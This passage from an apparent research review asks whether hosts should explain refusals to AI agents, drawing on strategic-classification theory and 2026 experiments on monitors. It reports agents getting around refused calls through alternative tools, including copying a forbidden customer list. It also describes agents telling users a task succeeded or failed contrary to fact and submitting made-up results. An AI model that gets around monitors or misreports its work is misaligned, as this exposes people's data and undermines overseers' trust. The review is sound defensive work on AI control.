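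Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the error rate with a hidden rule minus the error rate with an open one. Let *E* be the share of applicants whose outcome depends on whether the rule is hidden. They prove that an open rule would accept all of these applicants and a hidden one rejects them all. Some are creditworthy (*E*⁺) and the rest are not (*E*⁻), so the price of opacity is

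*E*⁺ − *E*⁻ = *E* − 2*E*⁻

The open rule would misclassify every applicant in *E*⁻, so *E*⁻ can't be larger than that rule's error rate, *e*. Secrecy therefore makes the bank less accurate whenever *E* > 2*e*. Otherwise, secrecy may hurt or help, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases where it helped.

They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. When each applicant had seen only a few other outcomes, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. Even with 4,096 outcomes to learn from, the difference was about four points. Secrecy hurt many creditworthy applicants. When applicants had very few examples, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of those the open rule would have accepted. People with few connections on the site did worse because they had less to learn from.

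A hidden monitor can hurt honest agents in the same way. An agent with a list of invented customers might get the list approved by marking it as test data, but only if the agent knows that the marking matters. Otherwise it may change the wrong thing or give up.

The price of opacity, however, weights both kinds of error equally, while a company may consider one leaked customer list much worse than one mistaken refusal. If a false approval is *w* times as bad as a false refusal, secrecy is the better choice whenever *w* · *E*⁻ > *E*⁺. With *w* = 100, secrecy is better if more than about one in a hundred of the affected actions is dangerous.

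An agent can also adapt more easily than a loan applicant. Applicants can change their details only so far, and the bank can set its bar to allow for that. An agent needs almost no effort to copy a file instead of moving it. If an open rule is this easy to get around, its error rate is high and the condition *E* > 2*e* is hard to meet.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reached a result even less favorable to secrecy in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* In their model, the decision-maker updates the rule after each applicant. The applicants know only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In some circumstances, secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In others, the factor is the number of different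 starting points that applicants can disguise as the same one.

Both factors describe worst cases for a decision-maker who never randomizes, and both assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly. The second factor also appears when the rule is public, if people who have no chance of passing change their details anyway.

A decision-maker can disclose part of its rule instead of all or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker who can narrow down the possible rules without identifying the actual one. An employer, for example, might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover, but not the questions. In one of the paper's examples, imitating a qualified applicant lowers an unqualified applicant's utility by 0.75, and being accepted raises it by 1. Imitation is worthwhile if the applicant knows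 the rule, but not if they think it has only a 50% chance of working.

Cohen and colleagues show that partial disclosure can lead to more accurate decisions than full disclosure or none, because it can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. A monitor may get this effect by telling the agent that it needs the data owner's approval. An honest agent can ask for approval and receive it, but an agent under an attacker's control gains little from the message.

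### Rules that remain safe when known

The condition that an open rule should make few mistakes resembles Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Cryptographers usually state this as a requirement that only the key be secret. A key is short, and if it leaks, its owner can replace it much more easily than an entire system.

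Hardt and colleagues applied similar reasoning to decision rules in the 2016 paper that introduced the standard model of strategic classification. In a passage that Ghalme and colleagues quote, they wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution", since a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. For example, the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA keeps its formula secret, but volunteers began collecting people's scores to work it out.

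Some of an agent's restrictions already satisfy the principle. If the vendor's folder accepts files only from accounts with a particular credential, and the agent doesn't have it, the company can publish the whole arrangement. The credential is the key, and an administrator can replace it. A classifier has no key that can be replaced this way. It mistakenly approves some dangerous actions, and if someone discovers one, the company may have to retrain the classifier.

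Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a rule, and a company may reasonably keep quiet about a classifier it knows is imperfect. But secrecy helps only until others learn the rule from the classifier's decisions.

### What the searcher wants

The limit in bits depends only on the number of answers, so it holds for any searcher, however they use those answers. The guarantees from Dwork and colleagues and from Blum and Hardt also hold for an analyst who is trying to fool the test. These results are therefore suitable for planning against an attacker, but they can't be used to predict how an ordinary agent will behave.

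Strategic classification does make a prediction, but it assumes that people have narrow aims. Applicants in its models want to be accepted, don't care why the rule exists, and make the easiest change that seems likely to work. If a bank explained that it rejects people with heavy debts because they often end up in trouble, these applicants would look for ways to appear less indebted, and none would decide against the loan. But an agent that learns about the policy on customer data may abandon the attempt. The models leave out this response, although it is the main reason to expect that explanations improve compliance.

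Blum and Hardt offer some evidence that the effect of feedback depends on the aims of the people receiving it. In the Kaggle competition they examined, the scores were detailed enough for participants to overfit badly, yet little overfitting occurred. They suggest that in cases like this, if people use the scores only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best, they ignore the rest of the information, and the effect is the same as if the Ladder had withheld it.

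## Experiments that change what the refusal says

After a refusal, an ordinary agent may drop the task or look for another way to finish it, and we can't predict which from theory. Experiments can test this by giving an agent the same task, blocking the same call and changing only the message. Lian and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind to learn why agents switch to another tool after a refusal. The message might suggest the other tool, the agent might find it by itself, or the agent might mistake the refusal for a fault. The remedy depends on the cause, because rewording the message does little good if the agent would have found the other tool anyway.

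### One failure, described three ways

Lian and colleagues wrote 43 scenarios in six areas of office work, such as files, payments and access control. In each, the agent's first call fails, and another tool could produce the same effect. The agent receives one of three failure messages: the host refused the call under a particular policy, a technical fault occurred, or the call failed, with no reason given.

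They also varied how much the agent could learn about the other tool. In some runs the tool was missing, and in others it was available but nothing mentioned it. In the rest, the agent received a recovery hint, which was one sentence of ordinary troubleshooting advice that named the other tool. The hint appeared either in the failure message or in the result of an unrelated call, and its wording was the same regardless of what caused the failure.

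This makes twelve conditions. Nine low-cost models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot each went through every scenario five times per condition, except for some missing runs for one model, giving 23,056 runs in total. The tools were simulated, so a script judged each run by checking whether the agent had called the other tool in a way that would produce the effect. Such a call is a workaround after a refusal, but it is what the user would want after a fault.

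The table shows how often each model took the other route in the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests. In the remaining eight scenarios, the request itself was improper.

| Model | Refusal | Fault | Unexplained failure | Refusal with hint | Fault with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 38% | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 67% | 66% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22% | 50% | 49% | 86% | 99% |
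| GPT-5 nano | 15% | 65% | 74% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 53% | 55% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3% | 17% | 21% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 21% | 30% | 46% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 55% | 50% | 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6% | 27% | 27% | 3% | 43% |

Without a hint, every model took the other route less often after a refusal than after a fault. The gap ranged from 9 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 50 for GPT-5 nano. The models treated an unexplained failure much like a fault, and each model's rates for the two differed by at most 9 points. On average, they took the other route in 16% of runs after a refusal, 44% after a fault and 46% after an unexplained failure.

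These averages are a reason against withholding explanations from agents. A bare refusal gives an agent no more information than an unexplained failure does, and after unexplained failures the agents took the other route almost three times as often as when they knew about the policy. They weren't being defiant, because they had no way of knowing that a policy was involved.

The coding agents in *Permission Denied* were similarly persistent. The operating system enforced the restrictions, and the agents saw them only as bare errors. Under the strictest configuration, 2.7% of runs ended early in failure, compared with 2.4% without restrictions. The researchers read 200 restricted runs by one agent and found that the extra cost came almost entirely from abandoning the blocked path and building another. Many of these detours were legitimate, and the evaluation measured their cost and success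 without counting violations.

### What a single hint does

Adding the hint to the refusal raised the workaround rates of seven models from 3–30% to 46–100%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase, at 42 percentage points (95% interval: 28 to 57). Lian and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole scenarios, because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results.

The hint removed the difference in how GPT-4o mini responded to refusals and faults. With the hint, the model took the other route in 100% of runs after a refusal and 99% after a fault, even though the refusal still named the host's policy as the cause.

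Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash resisted the hint, but they also recovered less often from faults, where recovery was the right response. When a fault came with a hint, they completed the task in 62% and 43% of runs, respectively, compared with 84% to 99% for the other seven models. When a refusal came with a hint, DeepSeek Flash usually wrote to the user instead of calling a tool, and some of its apparent compliance may be a general tendency to stop after any failure. Kimi K3 did respond to the reason. With the hint, its rates after faults and refusals differed by 45 points, the largest gap of any model.

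The wording of the hint made little difference to some models. Lian and colleagues tested three versions on four models, placing each version in the result of an unrelated call. Directly recommending the other tool changed the workaround rate by at most five percentage points compared with the ordinary hint. When the hint only mentioned the tool's name, GPT-6 Luna used a workaround in 76% of runs, compared with 83% for the ordinary hint. The difference was larger for GPT-4o mini, which used a workaround in 59% of runs when the hint only mentioned the name and 97% with the ordinary hint.

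More serious consequences didn't make the agents more careful. Lian and colleagues rated 24 of the scenarios as high-risk, for instance because the refused action would expose sensitive data or disable a security control. When the refusal included the hint, the nine models carried out 62% of these actions and 60% of the medium-risk ones. Even when the request itself was improper, the six OpenAI models found a workaround in 40% to 80% of runs.

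In these runs, a script fixed the conversation up to the failure, which might have pushed the agents toward continuing. Four of the models therefore also did runs in which they planned every step themselves. In the runs where they reached the refusal before using the other tool, the workaround rates were 91% for GPT-4o mini, 77% for GPT-6 Luna, 55% for GPT-5.4 nano and 13% for DeepSeek Flash. The script could explain part of GPT-5.4 nano's original 72%, but not the effect as a whole.

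### The same test on real software

Lian and colleagues then gave three of the models the customer list task on real software, using OpenAI's Agents SDK and a standard file server. The customer records were invented, but the agents' actions changed real files, and the researchers checked the disk to see where the list ended up. The host refused to move the list into the vendor's folder and stated the policy. Each model ran ten times per condition.

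GPT-4o mini respected the refusal in all ten runs without a hint and told the user about the policy. With the hint, it put the list in the vendor's folder in nine of ten runs. Each time it copied the file, a method that neither the hint nor the host's rule mentioned. It never used the tool named in the hint, so blocking that tool would have prevented none of the nine workarounds. Lian and colleagues conclude that the agent learned from the hint that the goal was still within reach, and was left to choose the route.

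The user would not have found out either, because in all nine runs the agent's final message reported success and mentioned neither the refusal nor the policy.

The other two models provide little evidence about the hint, because only nine of their 40 runs under the policy led to a refusal. The list didn't reach the folder in any of those nine. In 21 of the other runs, the models copied the file right away without being refused. In the remaining ten, GPT-6 Luna read a note explaining the vendor's access and declined before trying anything. The evidence for the hint's effect on real software therefore comes from 20 runs of one older model.

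No refusal message can prevent the 21 direct copies either, because an agent that doesn't trigger the rule never sees the message. In one of these runs, GPT-6 Luna copied the file and then told the user that it couldn't put the file in the folder. The user would have believed that the list was safe when the vendor could already collect it.

When the host instead blocked every tool that could write to the vendor's folder, the list never reached the folder in any of the 60 runs. GPT-4o mini still tried to copy the file in all ten runs with the hint and in none without it. The message affected what the agent attempted, but whether it succeeded depended on which tools the rule blocked.

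### Reasons and hints as separate causes

In the main study, the host told the agent both that its call had been refused and which policy forbade it. Lian and colleagues did not test a message that discloses the refusal but not the policy. Such a message might restrain agents just as well, in which case a host could withhold the details with little downside. *LEANGUARD* and *MetaPermit* (2026) do compare refusals with and without explanations, but mainly to see whether agents then finish their tasks properly.

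The reasons in the study also described the policy behind a refusal rather than the mechanism that enforced it. A reason that names only the blocked command may act more like a hint about how to get around the block, and the experiment can't show how agents would respond to it.

*Search Engines Never Say No* separated the levels of feedback more cleanly, although its search tool refused because it had found nothing rather than because a rule forbade the search. The researchers removed the answers to their questions from the search index, so the agent should have said that it didn't know. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 50% of cases after a bare code, 57% after an explanation, and 81% after an explanation with advice to try another query or answer "unknown". For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the figures were 90%, 94% and 97%.

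In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the effect of stating a failure's cause separately from the effect of suggesting a next step. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) They tested five OpenAI models on 168 scenarios. In some scenarios, the agent lacked a permission that it could restore by logging in again, and the task allowed it to do so. When the message gave only the cause, no agent recovered. General advice to renew the authorization raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%.

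Another experiment tested rate limits, which restrict how often an agent can call a service. Repeating the rejected call would have worked. After an uninformative error message, the agents completed 59% of these tasks. When the message explained that they had reached a rate limit, they completed only 5%, because most of them stopped. Naming the call to repeat raised the figure to 88%. As in Lian and colleagues' study, the reason made agents stop and the hint made them continue. But continuing was permitted here, so the result doesn't measure willingness to break a rule.

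A hint can also be advice to stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied a coding agent that needed data from a service that denied it access. When the software running the model added advice to tell the user what had happened, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without this advice, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another. In the remaining runs, it wrote a results file anyway, which could only contain made-up data.

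The advice may not explain the whole effect, because the software also repeated the error in a new message after the failed call. Elsewhere in the study, placement made a large difference. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors it couldn't fix when given only the original error. It stopped after only 2% when the software deleted the failed call and put advice to stop in the user's earlier request. It always stopped when the software left the failed call in place and put the same advice in a new message.

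Lian and colleagues recommend keeping all recovery advice out of refusals. Their experiment supports a narrower rule, because every hint in it led to the forbidden result. They didn't test advice to ask the data's owner for approval, or to stop and inform the user. Woo and colleagues' results suggest that such advice can help. But Lian and colleagues also surveyed public policy files and found that policy authors sometimes write harmful recovery advice.

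### Stronger models

All nine models in the main study were cheap, and Lian and colleagues ran three of them with reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before it acts might detect that the hint conflicts with the policy. The results show no clear trend to extrapolate from. Moonshot's newer model followed the hint far less often than its older one, but GPT-6 Luna followed it more often than GPT-5.6 Luna.

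Xu and Wu tested five models, including the much more capable GPT-6 Astra, all with high reasoning effort. In one set of scenarios, the agent's login had expired, and it could have logged in again with its own tools. Some messages instead told it to run a terminal command, which it could not do. Compared with a message that gave only the cause, this advice lowered GPT-5.5's recovery rate from 76% to 58% and GPT-6 Astra's from 75% to 6%. GPT-6 Astra usually left the user to fix the problem.

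A more capable model can therefore take the advice in an error message more literally. It might then be more likely to follow a hint about how to get around a refusal, but it might just as well pay more attention to the policy stated beside the hint. Xu and Wu's scenarios contained no conflict between a hint and a policy, so they can't show which the model would follow.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* suggests that strong agents rarely try to cross a boundary. It tested three coding agents in situations such as a service refusing access while an alternative was marked off limits. In 90 runs, a barrier blocked and recorded any forbidden request. Agents tried to cross in five of them, all involving an agent running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol never tried in these runs. But in 60 runs without a barrier, Codex made two of the four crossings. Some situations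 included planted text urging the agent to take the forbidden action. When a service refused access, though, the agents had a warning against the alternative, while the hint in Lian and colleagues' study pointed toward it.

### What the host can change

Lian and colleagues tested several remedies in 11,352 further runs with four models, three that followed the hint and one that resisted it. In these runs, the failure message contained the hint unless the remedy removed it. The table shows the workaround rate in the 24 high-risk scenarios and the rate of recovery from faults in the 35 ordinary ones.

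| Remedy | High-risk workarounds | Recovery from faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove hints from all failure messages | 18% | 34% |
| Remove hints from refusals only | 18% | 82% |
| Instruct the agent not to work around refusals | 39% | 71% |
| Add that it may recover from faults | 46% | 80% |
| Label refusals clearly | 44% | 77% |
| Have another model check each call | 7% | 9% |
| Remember forbidden results | 0% | 81% |
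| Remember forbidden results and remove hints from refusals | 0% | 82% |

Removing the hint from refusals eliminated most workarounds and left recovery almost unchanged. The host can do this because it can distinguish a refused call from a failed one, even if the agent can't. It doesn't need to hide the reason for the refusal, and none of the remedies did. The remaining 18% workaround rate matches the rate for refusals that never contained a hint, so it reflects agents that find the other tool by themselves.

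This remedy works only for messages the host writes. Some tools check permissions themselves and return the refusal and the hint in the same result. The host may be unable to tell this result from a fault, so the tool's developer has to leave out the hint.

Instructions and labels helped some models much more than others. An explicit rule against working around refusals lowered GPT-6 Luna's high-risk workaround rate from 72% to 17%, but GPT-4o mini's only from 96% to 85%. With labeled refusals, GPT-4o mini's rate stayed at 96%, even though the refusals said that the ban covered the effect "by any tool" and the agent's instructions explained that tool suggestions don't grant permission.

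The model that checked each call blocked 90% of the calls it reviewed after a refusal and 88% of those after a fault, despite instructions to allow recovery from faults. Lian and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the checker, the model that had been worst at telling refusals from faults. A stronger model might do better, but it would still have to infer the cause of the failure from the same text the agent receives.

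With the memory, a refusal applies to an effect instead of a single call. The host records the refused effect and blocks every later call that would produce it, whichever tool the agent uses. Lian and colleagues use the memory to implement their requirement that no path should lead to a refused effect.

The zero in the table follows from this design. The memory recognized forbidden effects with the same scripted test that decided whether a run counted as a workaround, so no workaround could get past it. The memory also never blocked a recovery from a fault in 516 runs, but a fault adds no effects to the memory, so it had nothing to block.

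The memory had to block a later call in 61% of runs when refusals still contained hints, and in 15% when they didn't. Outside the laboratory, the host will sometimes fail to recognize a forbidden effect, so an agent that attempts fewer workarounds has fewer chances to find one that the host misses.

The hard part is recognizing the effect. For the customer list, the host has to detect that a copy, a renamed file or a summary containing the same names would each give the vendor the data. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that compares later calls with refused ones by their effect and target, and sends uncertain matches to a more careful reviewer.

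The host can also block too much. If it records only that the agent may not write to the vendor's folder, it will block a version of the list with all personal details removed, even if the policy allows one. Lian and colleagues' scenarios couldn't reveal this problem, because the agent's only proper response was to stop. Each scenario offered only one alternative tool, and each refusal ruled out the whole effect.

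They also assumed that every policy was correct and that nobody could lift a refusal. With an ordinary monitor, a memory that lasts for the session would turn one false positive into a ban on reaching the harmless result by any route. It would also block an agent that had since obtained the missing approval, unless the host could delete the entry.

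## Experiments on whether feedback helps agents comply

Every hint in Lian and colleagues' study led to the forbidden result, but many refusals leave the agent a permitted way to finish its task. Several experiments from 2026 show how well agents use feedback in such cases.

### Refusals that cite a rule

*LEANGUARD* tested customer service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks in which another model played the customer. Each model did every task once without a monitor, once with a monitor that refused calls without explanation, and once with the same monitor giving feedback. The feedback named the rules that the refused call had failed, gave the evidence and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

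| | Bare refusals | Refusals with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions later recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a judge flagged for breaking the wider policy | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Agents with feedback wasted fewer calls. They also recovered more refused actions, meaning they met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. If feedback made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 (p = 0.02).

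Even with feedback, agents recovered fewer than one in ten refused actions. Yet across both conditions, the agent had a permitted next step, such as looking up the customer first or correcting an amount, after 1,269 of the 1,613 refusals under the policy. In 534 of those 1,269 cases, though, the agent had called a tool outside its own set, usually one on the customer's phone. The right response was to use one of its own tools, which doesn't count as recovering the refused action.

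It is less certain that feedback helps agents complete more tasks. Agents completed 958 of 1,390 tasks with bare refusals and 986 with feedback, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.13). The 14 additional recoveries can directly explain at most half of the 28 additional completions. The simulated customer's replies also varied between runs, so two runs of the same task could diverge before the monitor refused anything.

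The largest model completed 75.9% of tasks with bare refusals but only 71.2% with feedback. In 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare refusals, the run with feedback contained no refusals, so the feedback can't have caused the failure. Random variation between runs may also account for some of the gains in the other four models.

### The rise in flagged runs

The judge flagged more runs with feedback (88 of 1,349) than with bare refusals (75 of 1,346), but the difference is well within the range of chance (p = 0.30). Without a monitor, it flagged 131 of 1,346. If the runs are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval goes from 0.8 percentage points fewer flagged runs with feedback to 2.8 points more. The data therefore don't show that feedback did harm, but they also don't rule out that it raised the share of flagged runs by about half compared with bare refusals.

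The judge was the largest of the five language models under test, and it graded its own runs as well as those of the other models. The monitor had approved every call the judge objected to, so each objection reflects either a gap in the monitor's rules or a disagreement about the facts.

If reading the rules had taught agents what the rules didn't cover, agents given feedback should have committed more violations that no rule covered. The judge found 35 such calls with bare refusals and 34 with feedback. Nearly all of the increase came from calls that the rules did cover, where objections rose from 48 to 60. Some of these objections were mistaken. For example, the judge objected when agents activated roaming for customers whose phones were abroad, because it couldn't see the record of where the phones were.

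Others may have been justified. A separate model simulated the screen where customers confirmed actions, and sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. An agent that learns it needs a confirmation has a reason to seek one, and might then benefit from such a mistake. Disputes about consent on actions that required a confirmation rose from 33 to 38, too small a change to show whether this happened.

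### Why a checked rule can be public

The rules in *LEANGUARD* are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The host runs a call only if

- at least one permission covers it,
- every requirement that applies to it holds,
- no prohibition applies to it, and
- none of these checks ends in an error.

The researchers proved that the program making this decision follows the formal meaning of the rules for every possible policy and history. It takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events. An agent that has read the rule on confirmation can claim that the customer agreed, but the host ignores the claim. Each confirmation is valid only once, for one exact action. Missing data counts as an error, so leaving out information doesn't help the agent either.

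Knowing the rule therefore helps an agent only if the agent then follows it. Without a monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With the monitor, none of the 1,702 blocked calls ran, whether or not the agent received feedback.

The same method could make hints safer. After the experiment, the researchers used Lean to look for a small change to each refused call that would provably make it comply with the rules. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on behavior is unknown. But such a hint can't recommend a call that the rules forbid, as long as circumstances haven't changed since Lean found it.

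The proof doesn't establish whether the rules match what the company wants. A language model drafted the rules from the written policy, and people corrected the drafts. The rules cover only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The proof also assumes that the database is accurate and that every important call passes through the monitor.

The monitor also doesn't check what the agent writes in its replies. In a separate set of attacks, some could succeed through the text of a reply alone, for instance by misstating a policy to a customer. These succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the monitor and 30.2% with it. Similarly, even if a monitor blocked every tool that writes to the vendor's folder, an agent talking with the vendor could still recite the customer list.

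### A monitor that depends on a model

Many policies are too vague to write as exact rules. *MetaPermit* describes a compromise in which a language model answers five fixed questions about each tool call, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the arguments fit the request. A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a verdict.

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund an overpayment to Bob, and an attacker has planted a note in the transaction list that tells the agent to pay someone else. If the agent follows the note, the payment tool it calls fits the user's request but the recipient doesn't, so the monitor refuses the call and explains that the user never mentioned this recipient. The agent can then pay Bob, which the rules allow.

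To test how much the explanation matters, the researchers selected 70 attack cases that had led to refusals. They ran each case with the full explanation, with a generic message that the monitor had denied the call, and with a silent refusal. MiniMax-M2.7 both served as the agent and answered the monitor's questions.

| | Full explanation | Generic refusal | Silent refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
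| Attack succeeded | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
| Task completed, among runs with a refusal | 50% | 33% | 35% |
| Two or more refusals, among runs with a refusal | 56% | 70% | 77% |

The full explanation differs from the generic refusal by only five completed tasks, and from silence by only seven. A rough 95% interval for the larger difference runs from 6 percentage points in favor of silence to 26 points in favor of the explanation. Many of the runs also can't help compare the messages, because they contained no refusal and the agent never encountered the message under test. The published percentages imply that only 40 runs with the generic message and 43 with silence contained a refusal.

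The two successful attacks are even weaker evidence. If two successes were distributed at random among the 140 runs with silence or a full explanation, both would land in the same condition about half the time. The benchmark may also have counted these attacks as successes by mistake. In the main evaluation with this model, it reported six successful attacks against the monitor, but in all six the attacker's text appeared only in the agent's reasoning, where the agent was rejecting it.

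The paper also tested the effect of disclosure more directly. The researchers gave the monitor 95 malicious calls, along with planted text that revealed the monitor's questions and approval rule and told it to give the answers that would lead to approval. The text lowered the monitor's estimate of risk for 17% of the calls, but the monitor still refused all 95, because the tool or the arguments didn't fit the user's request. Zero approvals in 95 calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The test also used only one style of planted text, and an attacker who could adapt the text might do better.

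The fixed rules always produce the same verdict from the same five answers, but the answers themselves can be wrong or inconsistent. When the researchers submitted 50 queries 20 times each, only 42% of the queries received the same verdict every time. An agent may therefore get a refused call approved by proposing it again. If explanations make agents less likely to repeat refused calls, as the figures above suggest, they may also prevent some of these accidental approvals.

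### Agents that receive no explanation

*Permission Denied* tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, three times each, with and without restrictions on network access, files and administrator privileges. When a restriction blocked an action, the agent saw only a system error, with no explanation.

On the 82 tasks that still had a permitted solution, the strictest restrictions lowered the success rate from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time (up from 12.0% to 16.4%) or ended with a wrong solution (up from 12.8% to 15.5%). The rate of early stops barely changed. A failed run counted as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth for its task, so this measure doesn't show whether the agent chose to give up or told the user why.

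Successful runs also used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, under the restrictions. The increase was concentrated in the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where successful runs used 70% more tokens. Successful runs of the other 50 tasks showed no measurable change.

The evaluation calls the agents' detours "workarounds", but most of them don't appear to have reached a forbidden result. The restrictions applied to every program an agent started, so a detour could succeed only through actions the system allowed. The researchers' own permitted solutions for the 32 affected tasks often installed software in the agent's workspace instead of system-wide, and an agent that does the same has made a safe recovery.

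Some detours are harder to classify. The network rule allowed connections to 205 domains, and agents could often download blocked software from one of these instead. Such a download complies with the policy if the company only wants its software to come from approved sources, but breaches it if the company blocked the original site to keep that software out. The evaluation specified what the agents could reach but not why, so breaches of this kind can't be counted.

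The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution. In 68% of their runs with complete records, the agent hit at least one restriction, compared with 14% for tasks whose standard solution still worked. An explanation might have told the agent to stop and inform the user. One of these tasks was to download a dataset and count its tokens, and 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number. In at least one of those runs, the restrictions had blocked the download and the agent had counted nothing. It may have remembered the number from its training. The agent broke no rule by submitting it, but a user would have believed the count was real.

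No group of agents received explanations, so the evaluation can't show how much of the extra effort explanations would have saved. Withholding explanations also doesn't guarantee that an agent stays unaware of the monitor. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha, 2026) found that some models, in rare cases, suspect monitoring from blocked actions alone.

### Where the message appears

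A host could also deliver the same refusal somewhere other than in the tool result. Woo and colleagues tested whether the location matters, using technical errors and 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each error came with one sentence of advice to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. When access was refused, the advice was to stop and tell the user.

One comparison tested the two placements described earlier for Llama 3.3 70B on two groups of models. Both groups chose the correct next action more often when the note came after the failed call, as a new message in the user's role, than when the software deleted the call and added the same note to the user's earlier request. The difference was 3.9 percentage points for the seven smaller models and 5.3 points for the six larger ones.

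Almost all of this difference came from Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Llama model with the same problem. Without them, the difference was −0.1 points in one group and −0.2 in the other. Stronger wording had no effect on the smaller model, which stopped in none of 60 cases even when the note told it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the note came in a new message.

Woo and colleagues also compared the new message with advice appended to the tool result, which is closer to how hosts deliver refusals today. The new message worked better for five of the seven smaller models and five of the six larger ones. But it also restated the failed call and its error, so placement may not explain the whole advantage.

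The results were less clear with errors inserted into real coding sessions. Keeping the failed call raised the share of correct actions from 51.1% to 55.6% with one model (p = 0.58) and from 45.6% to 57.8% with another (p = 0.027). The second difference shrank to 6.7 points (p = 0.21) when the researchers stopped counting responses that mixed the correct call with other calls as correct.

Moving the same note made little difference for most models, but for a few it determined whether they stopped at all. A host can't assume a refusal that works with one model will work with its replacement. Placing the message in the user's role also has a risk, because models tend to give that role more authority. If the message quotes an error from a tool, an attacker who controls the tool's output could use it to give the agent instructions. Woo and colleagues point out this danger but didn't test it.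 A host that writes its own refusals can avoid the danger by leaving out text from the tool.

### How much of the forbidden result the monitor covers

These experiments seem to contradict Lian and colleagues', in which one added sentence led most models to break the policy. In *LEANGUARD* and *MetaPermit*, the refusals included both reasons and advice, and very few forbidden actions got through. One likely cause of the difference is how completely each monitor covered the forbidden result. After a refusal, a breach requires the agent to try another route and the monitor to miss it:

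P(breach) = P(agent tries another route) × P(monitor misses that route)

Feedback mainly affects the first factor, so it can't cause a breach if the second is zero.

In Lian and colleagues' main scenarios, nothing blocked the other tool, so the second factor was 1. In *LEANGUARD* it is 0 for calls that the rules forbid, but not for replies or for parts of the policy that nobody turned into rules. In *MetaPermit* it is between 0 and 1. The monitor compares every call with the user's request, so switching tools doesn't get around it, but it relies on a model's answers, which can be wrong. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as both agent and monitor, 1.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.0% without the monitor. The restrictions in *Permission Denied* completely covered certain sites and folders, but might not achieve a company's purpose in restricting them.

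*LEANGUARD* also suggests that feedback can't make up for violations a monitor fails to catch. It tested ToolSafe, another monitor that gives agents feedback, on the same customer service tasks. Calls that broke the Lean rules took effect in 22 of 1,390 runs with ToolSafe and in 28 without any monitor, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). None took effect with the Lean monitor, but this is by design, because it enforces the same rules that were used to count violations.

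These studies differ in more than the monitor's coverage. In *LEANGUARD*, unlike in Lian and colleagues' scenarios, the agent had a permitted way to continue after most refusals, and the hint described it. The models also differ, and small Qwen models may be worse at finding gaps than the agents companies use. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to vary the monitor's coverage and the hint's content independently, while keeping the models and tasks the same.

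A test of whether feedback increases breaches would also have to be large. In *LEANGUARD*, feedback led to about one additional recovery per 100 runs. If a company considers one breach as bad as 100 lost recoveries, one additional breach per 10,000 runs would cancel that benefit. The proof makes testing for such a small increase unnecessary for calls that the rules cover. For everything else, showing that the breach rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs, even if none had a breach.

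## Whether training on a monitor's verdicts teaches concealment

The experiments so far tested finished models. Developers can also use a monitor's verdicts in training by giving a lower score to attempts the monitor catches. Unlike a refusal that an agent reads during one session, training changes the model's weights (its internal parameters), so the effect lasts.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores each attempt (the score is called the reward), and a program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can't penalize misconduct it misses, so the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by escaping detection.

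### One penalty, two possible lessons

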